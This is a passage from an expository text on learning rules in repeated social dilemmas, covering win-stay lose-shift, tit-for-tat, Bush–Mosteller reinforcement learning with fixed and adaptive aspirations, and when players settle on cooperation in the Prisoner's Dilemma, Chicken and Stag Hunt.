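| Between 1 and 3 | 3, 4 | 3 |
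| Between 3 and 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Above 4 | none | 2 |

Players with aspirations below 0 repeat their last move, even if it was a mistake, while players with aspirations above 4 switch after every round. In both cases, mistakes eventually make all four outcomes equally common, so the average payoff is 2. Players do worst when mutual defection just satisfies their aspiration.

A player can't fix this by raising only its own aspiration. If one player has an aspiration of 2 and the other 0.5, the first keeps trying to leave mutual defection and the second keeps exploiting its attempts. According to Tanabe and Masuda's formulas, the first player averages 1 per round, no more than it would have earned with the lower aspiration, and the second averages 2.6.

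### Constant defectors and the condition 2R > T + P

The rule's main weakness is its play against an opponent who always defects. A player with an aspiration of 2 gets 0 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects. Both payoffs are below its aspiration, so it alternates between cooperating and defecting for as long as the game lasts. Its average payoff is (S + P)/2, or 0.5, while the defector's is (T + P)/2, or 2.5.

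Whether defectors can spread among such players depends on what the others earn. Two win-stay, lose-shift players get R each, apart from the cost of mistakes. A lone defector does worse than they do if R is greater than (T + P)/2, or

2R > T + P

With the payoffs used here, 6 is greater than 5 and the condition holds.

The same condition determines whether a player gains from a single deliberate defection. A player who defects once against a win-stay, lose-shift partner and then returns to the rule gets T and then P, instead of R twice. If the player values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, defecting gains T − R and loses γ(R − P). The loss is larger if γ is greater than (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1/2 here. As γ approaches 1, this condition becomes 2R > T + P.

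Defecting is still the best reply in a single round. But for players who care enough about the next round, following win-stay, lose-shift is a best reply to another player who does the same. Two such players can therefore both play a best reply and get the highest joint payoff, although they don't know that their rule has this property.

Learners that try to maximize can also end up playing win-stay, lose-shift. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Q-learners, which estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation and usually choose the action with the higher estimate. The learners remember both players' last actions, and they play a version of the game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Win-stay, lose-shift is a stable outcome of this learning if γ is greater than c/(b − c), which is the threshold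 above written in terms of b and c. In simulations the learners reliably reached this outcome, so they came to act as if they had an aspiration between P and R, although they have none.

### Tit-for-tat and the simulations of 1993

Before the 1990s, the best-known rule for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized. Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly, but the players in those tournaments made none. If both players use tit-for-tat and Row defects by accident, Column copies the defection in the next round while Row copies Column's earlier cooperation. They then take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2 each, until another mistake moves them to mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

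*Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) calculates average payoffs for four strategies when mistakes are rare. With the payoffs used here, each row strategy earns the following amounts against each column strategy.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Always defect** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
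| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

Tit-for-tat does better than win-stay, lose-shift against constant defectors, but two tit-for-tat players do worse together than two win-stay, lose-shift players. Tit-for-tat also does not exploit unconditional cooperators. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a player who always cooperates earns 3 while the others earn 2, so unconditional cooperation spreads and defectors can then invade.

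A win-stay, lose-shift player that defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator gets a payoff of 4 and keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. This exploitation lowers the cooperators' payoffs, but it prevents them from spreading and so removes easy targets for defectors.

In 1993, the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund used simulations to test how win-stay, lose-shift fares in evolution. In these simulations, which Brembs describes, a strategy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. Every probability was between 0.001 and 0.999, so even the most predictable players had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing the unexpected in each round.

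Each of the 40 simulations started with a population that cooperated half the time after every outcome. Strategies then grew more or less common according to their payoffs. About once every 100 generations, a small number of players with a new, randomly chosen strategy joined the population.

In more than 80% of the simulations, a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift came to dominate, usually after a long time. In one run, players who nearly always defected dominated the population until generation 92,000, when a strategy close to tit-for-tat displaced them. A more forgiving version replaced it but became too lenient, and the defectors returned. After a second invasion by tit-for-tat, a new strategy took over and lasted until generation ten million. It cooperated with a probability of 0.999 after mutual cooperation, 0.946 after mutual defection, and less than 0.01 otherwise.

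The payoffs may be part of the reason the figure is 0.946 rather than closer to 1. Nowak and Sigmund used the traditional values of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, for which 2R equals T + P. With mistakes in one round in a thousand, a constant defector among win-stay, lose-shift players earns 2.9985 per round, slightly more than the 2.995 those players earn among themselves. If they cooperate after mutual defection with a probability of 0.995 instead of 0.999, the defector's payoff falls to about 2.9945, while their own hardly changes. Brembs notes that this slightly more cautious version is evolutionarily stable against constant defectors.

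These payoffs also leave the rule open to a more selective exploiter, one who cooperates only after mutual defection. Against win-stay, lose-shift, this player cycles through mutual defection, mutual cooperation and successful exploitation, averaging (P + R + T)/3. That equals R when T is 5 but is 2.67 when T is 4, so the exploiter again does worse exactly when 2R > T + P. In another of Nowak and Sigmund's models, with 16 nearly deterministic strategies, this exploiter invaded win-stay, lose-shift, and the strategies' shares could oscillate chaotically.

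### When populations settle on the rule

Imhof and colleagues replaced simulations with an exact calculation for four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. In their model, individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, each offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual, and a few offspring switch to a random strategy. They calculated which strategy a large population plays almost all the time when these switches are very rare.

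When win-stay, lose-shift competes only with constant defection and payoffs have a small effect on reproduction, win-stay, lose-shift prevails if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is above 3. If payoffs have a large effect, b/c must be above about 3.6. The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 correspond to a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, with 1 added to every payoff, so b/c is exactly at the lower threshold. With these payoffs, both strategies earn an average of 1.75 in an evenly split population, and win-stay, lose-shift earns more than constant defection only if more than half of the population already uses it.

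Tit-for-tat makes it much easier for win-stay, lose-shift to get started. Tit-for-tat players earn about as much as constant defectors when they meet them, and more when they meet each other, so a small group can grow. Once tit-for-tat is common, a win-stay, lose-shift player earns 2 against it, like everyone else, but 3 against another win-stay, lose-shift player. With all four strategies present, win-stay, lose-shift prevails whenever b/c is above 2, which is the condition 2R > T + P again. Tit-for-tat itself never prevails, and Sigmund (1998), in *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Evolution of Reciprocation*, compares its role to that of a catalyst.

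Imhof and colleagues also added generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection. In a population of 10,000 with a b/c of 2, a version that forgave one defection in ten made up 67% of the long-run distribution, and win-stay, lose-shift made up only 2%. Win-stay, lose-shift made up 94% when b/c was 2.5 and nearly all of it when b/c was 3.

Win-stay, lose-shift no longer corrects mistakes if players take turns, as vampire bats do when they feed each other on different nights. According to Sigmund, simulations of this game favor a rule called Firm But Fair, which defects only after the other player defects without justification.

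More recent work makes the rule look less special. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations in which players copied more successful players and sometimes tried random strategies. With 1,000 players, each with a 1% chance per generation of trying a new strategy, the population reached the maximum payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma tested. This worked when the four probabilities could take intermediate values, but failed when players could choose only among the 16 nearly deterministic strategies, which include win-stay, lose-shift.

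Cooperation in Nowak's larger populations also survived when the cost was as high as 99.7% of the benefit. Pure win-stay, lose-shift can't explain this, since it loses to constant defection once the cost exceeds half the benefit. Nowak attributes the result to frequent experimentation, which keeps a variety of strategies in the population and so slows the drift toward unconditional cooperation that would let defectors invade.

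It is also unclear whether players should take their own last action into account, as win-stay, lose-shift does. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports that strategies that react only to the other player's actions can be more robust in evolving populations where players make mistakes.

### Learning the rule gradually

A player who switches after every disappointment reacts as strongly as possible to a single round. In *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, Kraines and Kraines (1993) instead studied a family of Pavlov strategies in which success and failure change the player's behavior gradually, much as conditioning does in animals. They found that these players learn to cooperate with many kinds of opponents, including copies of themselves, and that this cooperation is quite stable when players make mistakes. Pavlov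 players also exploit generous opponents until this leads to mutual defection, which lowers their own payoffs.

An example, not taken from their papers, shows how gradual learning affects recovery from a mistake. Suppose each player's probability of cooperating rises by 25 percentage points, up to 100%, after a round in which both did the same thing, and falls by 25 points, down to zero, after a round in which they did different things. Both players start out certain to cooperate, but Row defects by mistake, so both probabilities drop to 75%. The chance that both cooperate in the next round is then 56%, whereas players who switch immediately would both be certain to defect. But gradual learners may drift further from cooperation. They take about four rounds on average to become certain of cooperating again, compared with one for players who switch immediately.

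A player who learns gradually is still weak against constant defectors. In the example, each round of cooperation lowers the probability of cooperating by 25 percentage points, and each round of defection raises it by 25. These changes balance only if the player cooperates half the time in the long run, as a player who switches immediately does.

How fast a player should learn depends on how fast the others learn. *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise* (Kraines and Kraines, 1995) examined populations of only Pavlov players. Neither slower learners nor much faster ones could invade an established population. The much faster learners failed because they tended to overreact, and the version that adjusts immediately often did poorly.

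The example suggests how such a mismatch can arise. When a gradual learner defects by mistake, an immediate switcher starts defecting and continues for as long as the gradual learner keeps cooperating. By the time the gradual learner defects and the switcher returns to cooperation, the gradual learner's probability of cooperating may have fallen so far that it defects again. Kraines and Kraines found that faster learners had an advantage over the rest of the population only when the difference in speed was small, so fast learning could take over only through a series of small increases.

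## Bush–Mosteller learning with fixed aspirations in social dilemmas

Players who use Bush–Mosteller learning also change their behavior gradually, but the size of each change depends on how far the payoff is from the aspiration. The further a payoff is above the aspiration, the more it increases the player's probability of repeating the action.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who experimented on animals in the late 19th century. According to his Law of Effect, animals tend to repeat responses that bring satisfaction and avoid those that bring discomfort, and stronger feelings have stronger effects. Bush and Mosteller gave this learning a simple mathematical form in *Stochastic Models of Learning* (1955). The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied a version of their model to the Prisoner's Dilemma and two related games in *Learning Dynamics in Social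 Dilemmas* (2002). Ezaki, Horita and colleagues used reinforcement learning to explain how people behave in such games in larger groups in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016).

### One round by hand

In Macy and Flache's version, each player cooperates with some probability and updates it after every round. The player first turns its payoff into a stimulus, s:

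s = (payoff − A) / (largest possible distance between a payoff and A)

The stimulus is always between −1 and 1, and it is positive if the payoff exceeds the aspiration. As in the example with two coins, let q be the probability of the action the player has just taken. Then

- after a positive stimulus, q rises by l × s × (1 − q)
- after a negative stimulus, q falls by l × |s| × q

where l is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The probability of the other action changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. To calculate the stimulus, the player has to know how far from its aspiration a payoff can be.

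With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration of 2, the largest distance between a payoff and the aspiration is 2, so the stimuli are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and both players start out cooperating half the time. If Row defects and Column cooperates, Row gets 4, and its probability of defecting rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, from 50% to 75%. Column gets 0, and its probability of cooperating falls by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, from 50% to 25%. Both players now cooperate with a probability of 25%.

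| Outcome | Row's stimulus | Row's new probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Only Row cooperates | −1 | 25% |
| Only Row defects | 1 | 25% |
| Both defect | −0.5 | 62.5% |

Cooperation becomes more likely after a round in which both players did the same thing and less likely after one in which they did different things. Win-stay, lose-shift is the extreme case of this rule and has the same pattern with this aspiration. The table also shows that Row's new probability depends only on whether the two actions matched. The same is true of Column, so players who start with equal probabilities stay equal.

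### Why cooperation settles near 37%

Let p be the probability with which each player cooperates. Their actions match with a probability of p² + (1 − p)², and p then rises by (l/2)(1 − p). They differ with a probability of 2p(1 − p), and p then falls by lp. The expected change in p is therefore

(l/2)(1 − p)[p² + (1 − p)²] − 2lp²(1 − p)

which simplifies to

(l/2)(1 − p)(1 − 2p − 2p²)

This is zero if p is 1, or if

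2p² + 2p − 1 = 0

The positive solution is (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37. p tends to rise when it is below this value and fall when it is above. The learning rate affects only how fast p moves, not its resting point.

Macy and Flache call a point like this a self-correcting equilibrium, where the effects of players' satisfaction and disappointment cancel out on average. In this example, both players cooperate in about 13% of rounds, both defect in 40%, and one exploits the other in the remaining 46%. They average 1.73 each, which is more than the 1 they would each get if both chose their best reply, but much less than the 3 each that would maximize their joint payoff. Their average is also below their aspiration of 2, so they are not satisficing successfully either.

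The other solution, p = 1, is a self-reinforcing equilibrium. Both players are certain to cooperate and find the resulting payoff of 3 satisfactory, so neither has reason to change. Mutual cooperation also gives them the highest joint payoff.

### How a lucky run leads to lasting cooperation

Players can move from the first equilibrium to the second by chance if their actions match in enough consecutive rounds, even though the expected change in p is negative everywhere between 0.37 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, each match closes a quarter of the gap between p and 1, so four matches in a row raise p from 0.37 to 0.52, 0.64, 0.73 and then 0.80. Some of the early matches are likely to be mutual defections, which also make both players more cooperative because the outcome disappoints them. As p rises, a growing share of the matches are mutual cooperation.

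A single mismatch halves p and usually sends the players back toward 37%, but mismatches become less likely the longer a run lasts. From 37%, the chance that the players' actions match in every future round is about 1.8%. Most attempts fail within a few rounds, so the players can soon try again and don't have to wait long for one that succeeds. Macy and Flache call this process stochastic collusion.

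Near full cooperation, the average change in p, the probability of cooperating, is a misleading guide to what usually happens. If p is 99% for both players, then about 98% of the time their actions match and p rises by a quarter of a percentage point. The other 2% of the time, p falls by 49.5 points. The average change is a fall of about 0.7 points, yet there is a 92% chance that neither player ever defects again, because each round of mutual cooperation makes the next defection less likely.

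Izquierdo and colleagues examined endless runs of mutual cooperation. If each player starts with a 90% chance of cooperating, each one's chance of defecting is 10% in the first round and, as long as both keep cooperating, 7.5% in the second, 5.6% in the third, and so on. These chances shrink so fast that they add up to only 40% per player over an endless run. The probability that neither player ever defects is about 44%.

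Macy and Flache measured how often simulated players "locked in" to mutual cooperation, and in some experiments all of them did. Strictly speaking, this is impossible. If a player's probability of cooperating, p, starts between 0 and 1, it can get ever closer to 1 but never reach it, so some chance of defection always remains. When p equals exactly 1 in a simulation, the computer may have rounded it up. The lock-ins are still real in the sense that p approaches 1 and, from some round onward, neither player ever defects.

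### Fast and slow learners

A lower learning rate makes the lucky run much less likely, because each match closes less of the gap and the players need more matches in a row. For players starting at 37%, the chance that all future actions match falls from one in 55 at a learning rate of 0.5 to about one in 4,000 at 0.25 and about two in a quadrillion at 0.0625. The true chance of escape is somewhat higher, because slow learners can recover from an occasional mismatch, but it is still tiny.

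Izquierdo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of several learning rates, with both players initially cooperating half the time. With a learning rate of 1/2, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With a rate of 1/16, the players' probabilities of cooperating were still clustered around 37% after more than two million rounds.

Izquierdo and colleagues describe the stages of learning with terms borrowed from the economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson. The short run is the starting point. In the medium run, the players move toward an equilibrium, and in the long run they stay near the first one they reach. The ultralong run begins when the starting point no longer affects the system's behavior, or when the system has settled into a self-reinforcing equilibrium.

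These stages are hard to tell apart when learning is fast but distinct when it is slow. At a learning rate of one sixteenth, the expected distance from the 37% point halves about every ten rounds once the players are close to it. After that, p varies around 37% with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. It would have to move very far outside its usual range for cooperation to become established.

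*Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2007) makes this analysis rigorous. For small learning rates, the players almost certainly stay close to the path given by the expected changes if the number of rounds times the learning rate stays within a fixed limit. Halving the rate doubles the number of rounds needed to travel the same path, and random deviations shrink in proportion to the square root of the rate.

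This approximation fails without the limit on the number of rounds. The path of expected changes ends at 37%, but the players eventually reach lasting cooperation with probability 1, however slowly they learn. That guarantee may be irrelevant to anyone who wants to know what the players will do in a thousand rounds, since a firm that sets prices once a week, for example, could not wait two million rounds.

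### The range of aspirations that leads to cooperation

Macy and Flache found that stochastic collusion works only within a narrow range of aspirations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the aspiration has to be between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, which are 1 and 3 here.

The exact level within this range also matters. Applying the update rule with a learning rate of 0.5 gives the following figures. The last column shows the chance that two players who each currently have a 90% probability of cooperating will never defect again.

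| Aspiration | Self-correcting equilibrium | Chance of endless cooperation from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | 37% | 44% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 13% |
| 3.5 | 43% | 0 |

A higher aspiration makes mutual defection more disappointing, so the players cooperate more often at the self-correcting equilibrium. But it also makes mutual cooperation less satisfying, so a run of mutual cooperation raises the probability of cooperating toward 1 more slowly and is more likely to end in a defection. Mutual cooperation is therefore harder to sustain with an aspiration of 2.5 than with a lower one, even though 2.5 is closer to the payoff of 3 that both players would get from it.

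With an aspiration of 3.5, no outcome satisfies both players, so they never stop changing their behavior. They average about 1.86 each if they learn slowly enough to stay near the equilibrium. This is more than slow learners with an aspiration of 2 average, although only players with the lower aspiration can settle into earning 3.

At an aspiration of 0.5, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both satisfactory, so both are self-reinforcing equilibria. If the two players are equally likely to cooperate, that probability is expected to fall from every starting point between 0 and 1. Players who learn quickly can still end up cooperating by chance. In simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues with a learning rate of 0.5, about 70% of pairs who started with a 90% probability of cooperating ended up cooperating, and about 30% ended up defecting.

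An aspiration below 0 makes every payoff satisfactory, so each of the four outcomes is self-reinforcing and can last. The expected changes then follow the replicator dynamics, as Börgers and Sarin showed in 1997, which lead toward mutual defection, where each player chooses its best reply. Never being disappointed was ideal for the learner choosing between two coins, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it means that dissatisfaction cannot drive the players away from mutual defection.

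### Chicken and Stag Hunt

Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma may defect because they hope to exploit a cooperator and because they fear being exploited. Macy and Flache also studied two games, each with only one of these reasons to defect.

Chicken still has the temptation to defect but not the fear, because its payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Driving straight on, or defecting, is the best reply to a driver who swerves, but if both drive straight on, both get their worst payoff.

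In Stag Hunt, players still have reason to fear cooperating alone, but they are not tempted to defect against a cooperator. Two hunters can catch a stag together, while each can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best if the other hunter does the same and worst if the other goes after a hare, and the payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S. When both players cooperate, each is playing a best reply to the other, and their joint payoff is the highest possible.

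The next table compares the games, each with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. The first three results use an aspiration of 2, and the chance of endless cooperation also uses a learning rate of 0.5.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs T, R, P, S | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 3, 4, 1, 0 |
| Self-correcting equilibrium | 37% | 50% | 50% |
| Stimulus from mutual cooperation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
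| Chance of immediate, endless cooperation from 50% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| Outcomes that can last if A = 0.5 | mutual cooperation, mutual defection | mutual cooperation, either player exploiting the other | mutual cooperation, mutual defection |

Players cooperate more often at the self-correcting equilibrium in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual defection is more disappointing. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, so each round of it closes half of the gap between a player's probability of cooperating and 1, instead of a quarter. This makes players about ten times as likely to cooperate from the first round onward without ever stopping.

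In the ultralong run, an aspiration of 2 leads to mutual cooperation in all three games. Izquierdo and colleagues proved in 2007 that players will cooperate with probability 1 if their aspirations are below R and above the highest payoff they can guarantee themselves by sticking to one action, which is 1 in each of these games. If their aspirations are below 1, they converge to one of several self-reinforcing equilibria. Which one they reach depends on chance and on their starting probabilities, and all are possible if those probabilities are between 0 and 1.

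Stag Hunt also revealed a flaw in Macy and Flache's definition of a self-correcting equilibrium, which required the expected change in the players' probabilities of cooperating to be zero and both satisfaction and disappointment to be possible. With an aspiration of 0.5, two players who each cooperate with probability 50% meet both conditions. But if both probabilities rise slightly above 50% or both fall slightly below it, they tend to keep moving in the same direction, toward mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so the equilibrium doesn't correct itself. Izquierdo and colleagues therefore also required that players who start close enough to the equilibrium return to it when they follow the expected changes.

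Izquierdo (2008), in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*, explains that a self-reinforcing equilibrium is unstable under these expected changes if it isn't a Nash equilibrium, as with mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A Nash equilibrium can still be unstable, because stability also depends on how a deviation affects the other player. In the Stag Hunt, if one hunter deserts the stag, the other gets 0, far below an aspiration of 2, and becomes much less likely to cooperate. The most stable outcomes tend to be those in which deviating hurts only the player who deviates.

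Izquierdo also extended the convergence result to populations in which two randomly chosen players meet in each round. If everyone's aspiration is in the right range, they all end up cooperating with probability 1, although this takes longer in larger groups.

### Rare mistakes can undo cooperation

Lasting runs of cooperation depend on each player's chance of defecting shrinking toward zero. Izquierdo and colleagues tested what happens when players occasionally tremble, taking the opposite action to the one they chose. The chance of an accidental defection then never falls below a fixed level, so an endless run of mutual cooperation is impossible.

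The effect of mistakes depends on how quickly the players recover. Suppose two players with an aspiration of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5 are almost certain to cooperate. If one defects by accident, each player's probability of cooperating falls to about 50%. In simulations with one mistake per thousand actions, cooperation occasionally broke down but usually returned quickly. At a learning rate of 0.25, each mistake reduced cooperation less at first, but players who fell back to the self-correcting equilibrium often stayed there for a long time. More frequent mistakes reduced cooperation further.

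A mistake can have more lasting effects when the aspiration is 0.5. If one of two reliable cooperators defects by accident, the defector gets 4 and its probability of cooperating falls to about 50%. The other player gets 0, only slightly below its aspiration, so it still cooperates about 93% of the time. Further exploitation is likely and can lead both players to mutual defection.

Moving from defection to cooperation is much harder. If one of two reliable defectors cooperates by accident, it gets 0 and becomes even less likely to cooperate, while the other player gets 4 and becomes even more likely to defect. Their probabilities of cooperating rise, to about 36% each, only if both cooperate in the same round. When mistakes are rare, they therefore move players from cooperation to defection much more often than the other way.

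The simulations suggest that mutual defection is the only stochastically stable equilibrium here, meaning that players spend almost all their time near it as mistakes become very rare. Without mistakes, pairs who start at 90% are more likely to end up cooperating, but even a small rate of mistakes eventually erases the effect of the starting point and leads players to defect most of the time.

In *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), two learning agents played a repeated Stag Hunt without knowing the payoff matrix. They coordinated on the social optimum when they learned slowly and were prone to mistakes. Macy and Flache's players, by contrast, need fast learning to escape the self-correcting equilibrium within a reasonable time.

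### When aspirations follow payoffs

Only aspirations in a limited range lead to lasting cooperation. Macy and Flache tested whether players' aspirations would move into that range on their own by letting them adjust toward the payoffs the players received, a process they called habituation. Habituation made cooperation less stable and defection more stable.

Cooperation is less stable when aspirations adapt, because the players get used to it. For example, two players might each start with a 90% probability of cooperating, an aspiration of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, with the aspiration moving a fifth of the way toward each payoff. As they cooperate, their aspirations rise toward the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, which soon gives them almost no satisfaction and so hardly increases their probability of cooperating. If both cooperated in every round, this probability would approach 100%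 with a fixed aspiration of 2, but here it levels off at about 97%. At that level, one or the other defects about once every 15 rounds on average.

The first defection also does more harm to a player with an aspiration of 3. A payoff of 0 produces the strongest possible negative stimulus and halves the player's probability of cooperating. The defector gets 4, which still exceeds its aspiration, so it becomes more likely to defect again.

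Players get used to mutual defection in the same way. If both defect for long enough, their aspirations fall toward 1, and they are no longer dissatisfied enough to try cooperating. If only one tries cooperating, that player gets 0 and is discouraged, while the other gets 4 and is strongly encouraged to keep defecting.

In this model, the aspiration follows the players' payoffs and doesn't lead them to the highest joint payoff. But this result depends on how the players learn. Karandikar and colleagues, among others, have proved more favorable results for players with changing aspirations. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that those theorems assume players have inertia, a bias toward repeating their most recent action, and that Macy and Flache's players don't have it.

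### Does the rule settle down in other games?

Social dilemmas with two actions per player are a small and fairly orderly class of games. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) tested how often players' behavior converges under Bush–Mosteller learning and five other rules in games with randomly drawn payoffs.

Their explanation relies on best replies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who take turns choosing their best reply to each other soon reach mutual defection and stay there. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser always wants to switch, so the best replies cycle endlessly. A larger game can contain both cycles and stable outcomes. To estimate how often players would fail to settle, Pangallo and colleagues counted the actions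 per player that belong to cycles and divided that count by the sum of the count and the number of stable outcomes. A game with one stable outcome and one cycle in which each player uses two actions scores 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3.

They then generated 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and simulated learning from 100 random starting points in each. For all six rules, the score explained more than 75% of the variation in how often learning failed to settle, after grouping games with the same pattern of cycles and stable outcomes. Bush–Mosteller learners settled more often than the score predicted, but they too failed more often in games dominated by cycles. When they failed, one action dominated for a while before another replaced it, and each phase lasted much longer than the last.

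Cycles are rare in small games and common in large ones. Pangallo and colleagues' formula implies that if the two players' payoffs are unrelated, one in eight games with two actions per player has a cycle. With 30 actions per player, 84% of games have at least one cycle, and 36% have no stable outcome. Competition makes cycles more common. With ten actions per player and a correlation of −0.7 between their payoffs, meaning that outcomes good for one player tend to be bad for the other, only 2.7% of games have no cycle.

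These simulations differ from Macy and Flache's in two ways. The aspiration moved 20% of the way toward the player's expected payoff at each step instead of staying fixed. The learners also responded to expected payoffs rather than to the random outcomes of single rounds, as if they had observed many rounds before each update, so they could not benefit from the lucky runs that lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

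Pangallo and colleagues counted Bush–Mosteller learning as having settled if the probabilities of the main actions hardly changed during the last 1,000 of 5,000 steps. By that test, players could settle on mutual best replies, the highest joint payoff, or neither. Two slow learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma whose probability of cooperating stayed at 37% would also count as settled.

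## Adaptive aspirations when two players learn from each other

In Macy and Flache's model, players got used to cooperating, which made their cooperation less stable. But in several other models, two players whose aspirations follow their payoffs cooperate most of the time. In these models aspirations change slowly compared with behavior, so the other player can react to a defection before the defector gets used to the extra payoff.

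Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate and have aspirations of 3. After each round, each aspiration moves a tenth of the way toward the latest payoff. Row then tries defecting. If Column were a bandit arm and kept cooperating, Row would get 4 in every round. Its aspiration would reach 3.65 after ten rounds, and a payoff of 3 would no longer satisfy it.

But Column reacts to its payoff of 0 by defecting too. After a round of mutual defection, both return to cooperating, as they do under win-stay, lose-shift. By then Row's aspiration has risen to 3.1 and fallen back to 2.89, so a payoff of 3 is good enough again. Bendor and colleagues compare this pattern to the punishments that sophisticated players use to sustain cooperation, although Column is only reacting to its own bad result.

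### Aspirations that match long-run payoffs

In Bendor and colleagues' 1994 model, a player's aspiration stays the same during play but must equal the player's eventual average payoff. This condition alone rules out very little. If both players always defect and have aspirations of 1, each gets what it aspires to and has no reason to change. The same is true of every other pair of actions, even one in which a player always cooperates with a defector and aspires to 0.

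Bendor and colleagues therefore add trembles. Occasionally, a player forgets what it has learned and starts again with random probabilities for its actions. An outcome counts as an equilibrium only if the players spend almost all their time there when trembles are very rare.

Mutual cooperation passes this test. If both players aspire to slightly less than 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both, and neither player has an action that always satisfies that player and always disappoints the other. Bendor and colleagues proved that such players eventually settle on mutual cooperation if they never tremble. Rare trembles interrupt cooperation only briefly, so each player's average payoff is just under 3, in line with their aspiration.

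Most compromises fail the test. Suppose both players had an aspiration of 1.73, the average payoff of the slow learners in the previous section who cooperated 37% of the time. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so they would eventually learn to cooperate, and their average payoff would be 3 instead of 1.73. The same argument rules out any pair of average payoffs if a single outcome gives both players more than their averages and neither average equals a payoff in the table.

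This leaves mutual cooperation, mutual defection and possibly some lopsided outcomes in which one player averages more than 3 and the other between 1 and 3. Mutual defection survives because leaving it when both aspirations are 1 takes two simultaneous trembles, while a single tremble can end mutual cooperation.

### Protected equilibria and initial aspirations

Bendor and colleagues call a Nash equilibrium "protected" if a player who changes its action alone lowers its own payoff and does not hurt the other player. Mutual defection is an example. If one of two defectors starts cooperating, its payoff falls and the other's rises, so the first goes back to defecting and the other has no reason to change.

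Two friends go out for lunch every day but can't agree on a place beforehand. Each gets 3 if they meet at the good café, 1 if they meet at the bad one and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at the bad café is a Nash equilibrium, but a mistake can lead them away from it. If one friend goes to the good café by mistake, both get 0 and are disappointed. The other may then try the good café while the first goes there again out of inertia. Once they meet there, both are satisfied and keep going back. Bendor and colleagues proved in 1994 that the better meeting place is the only equilibrium outcome in games of this kind.

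The Stag Hunt is different because a hunter who switches alone from hares to the stag doesn't hurt the other hunter. The equilibrium in which both hunt hares is therefore protected, and both equilibria can last.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (2001), Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray let aspirations change, but only between long phases of play. After each phase, each player adjusts its aspiration toward the average payoff it has just earned. The steady states in which each player sticks to one action are all individually rational, meaning that no player gets less than it could guarantee itself, and each is either Pareto efficient or a protected Nash equilibrium.

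The converse is almost true. A Pareto-efficient outcome is a steady state if both players get strictly more than they could guarantee themselves. A protected equilibrium is also a steady state if any player who deviates does strictly worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation meets the first condition and mutual defection meets the second. An outcome in which one player exploits the other is also efficient, but it isn't individually rational, because the exploited player gets 0 and could guarantee itself 1 by defecting.

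Initial aspirations matter because a substantial range of them leads to each of these steady states. Two players who start with aspirations of 2, for example, learn to cooperate in the first phase, average about 3 and raise their aspirations toward 3. Two players who start at 0.5 mostly defect if trembles are rare. They average about 1, so their aspirations rise only to 1.

### Aspirations that follow each payoff

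Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, reached a more favorable conclusion with aspirations that change after every round. The new aspiration is a weighted average of the old one and the latest payoff:

A(t + 1) = (1 − h) × A(t) + h × payoff(t)

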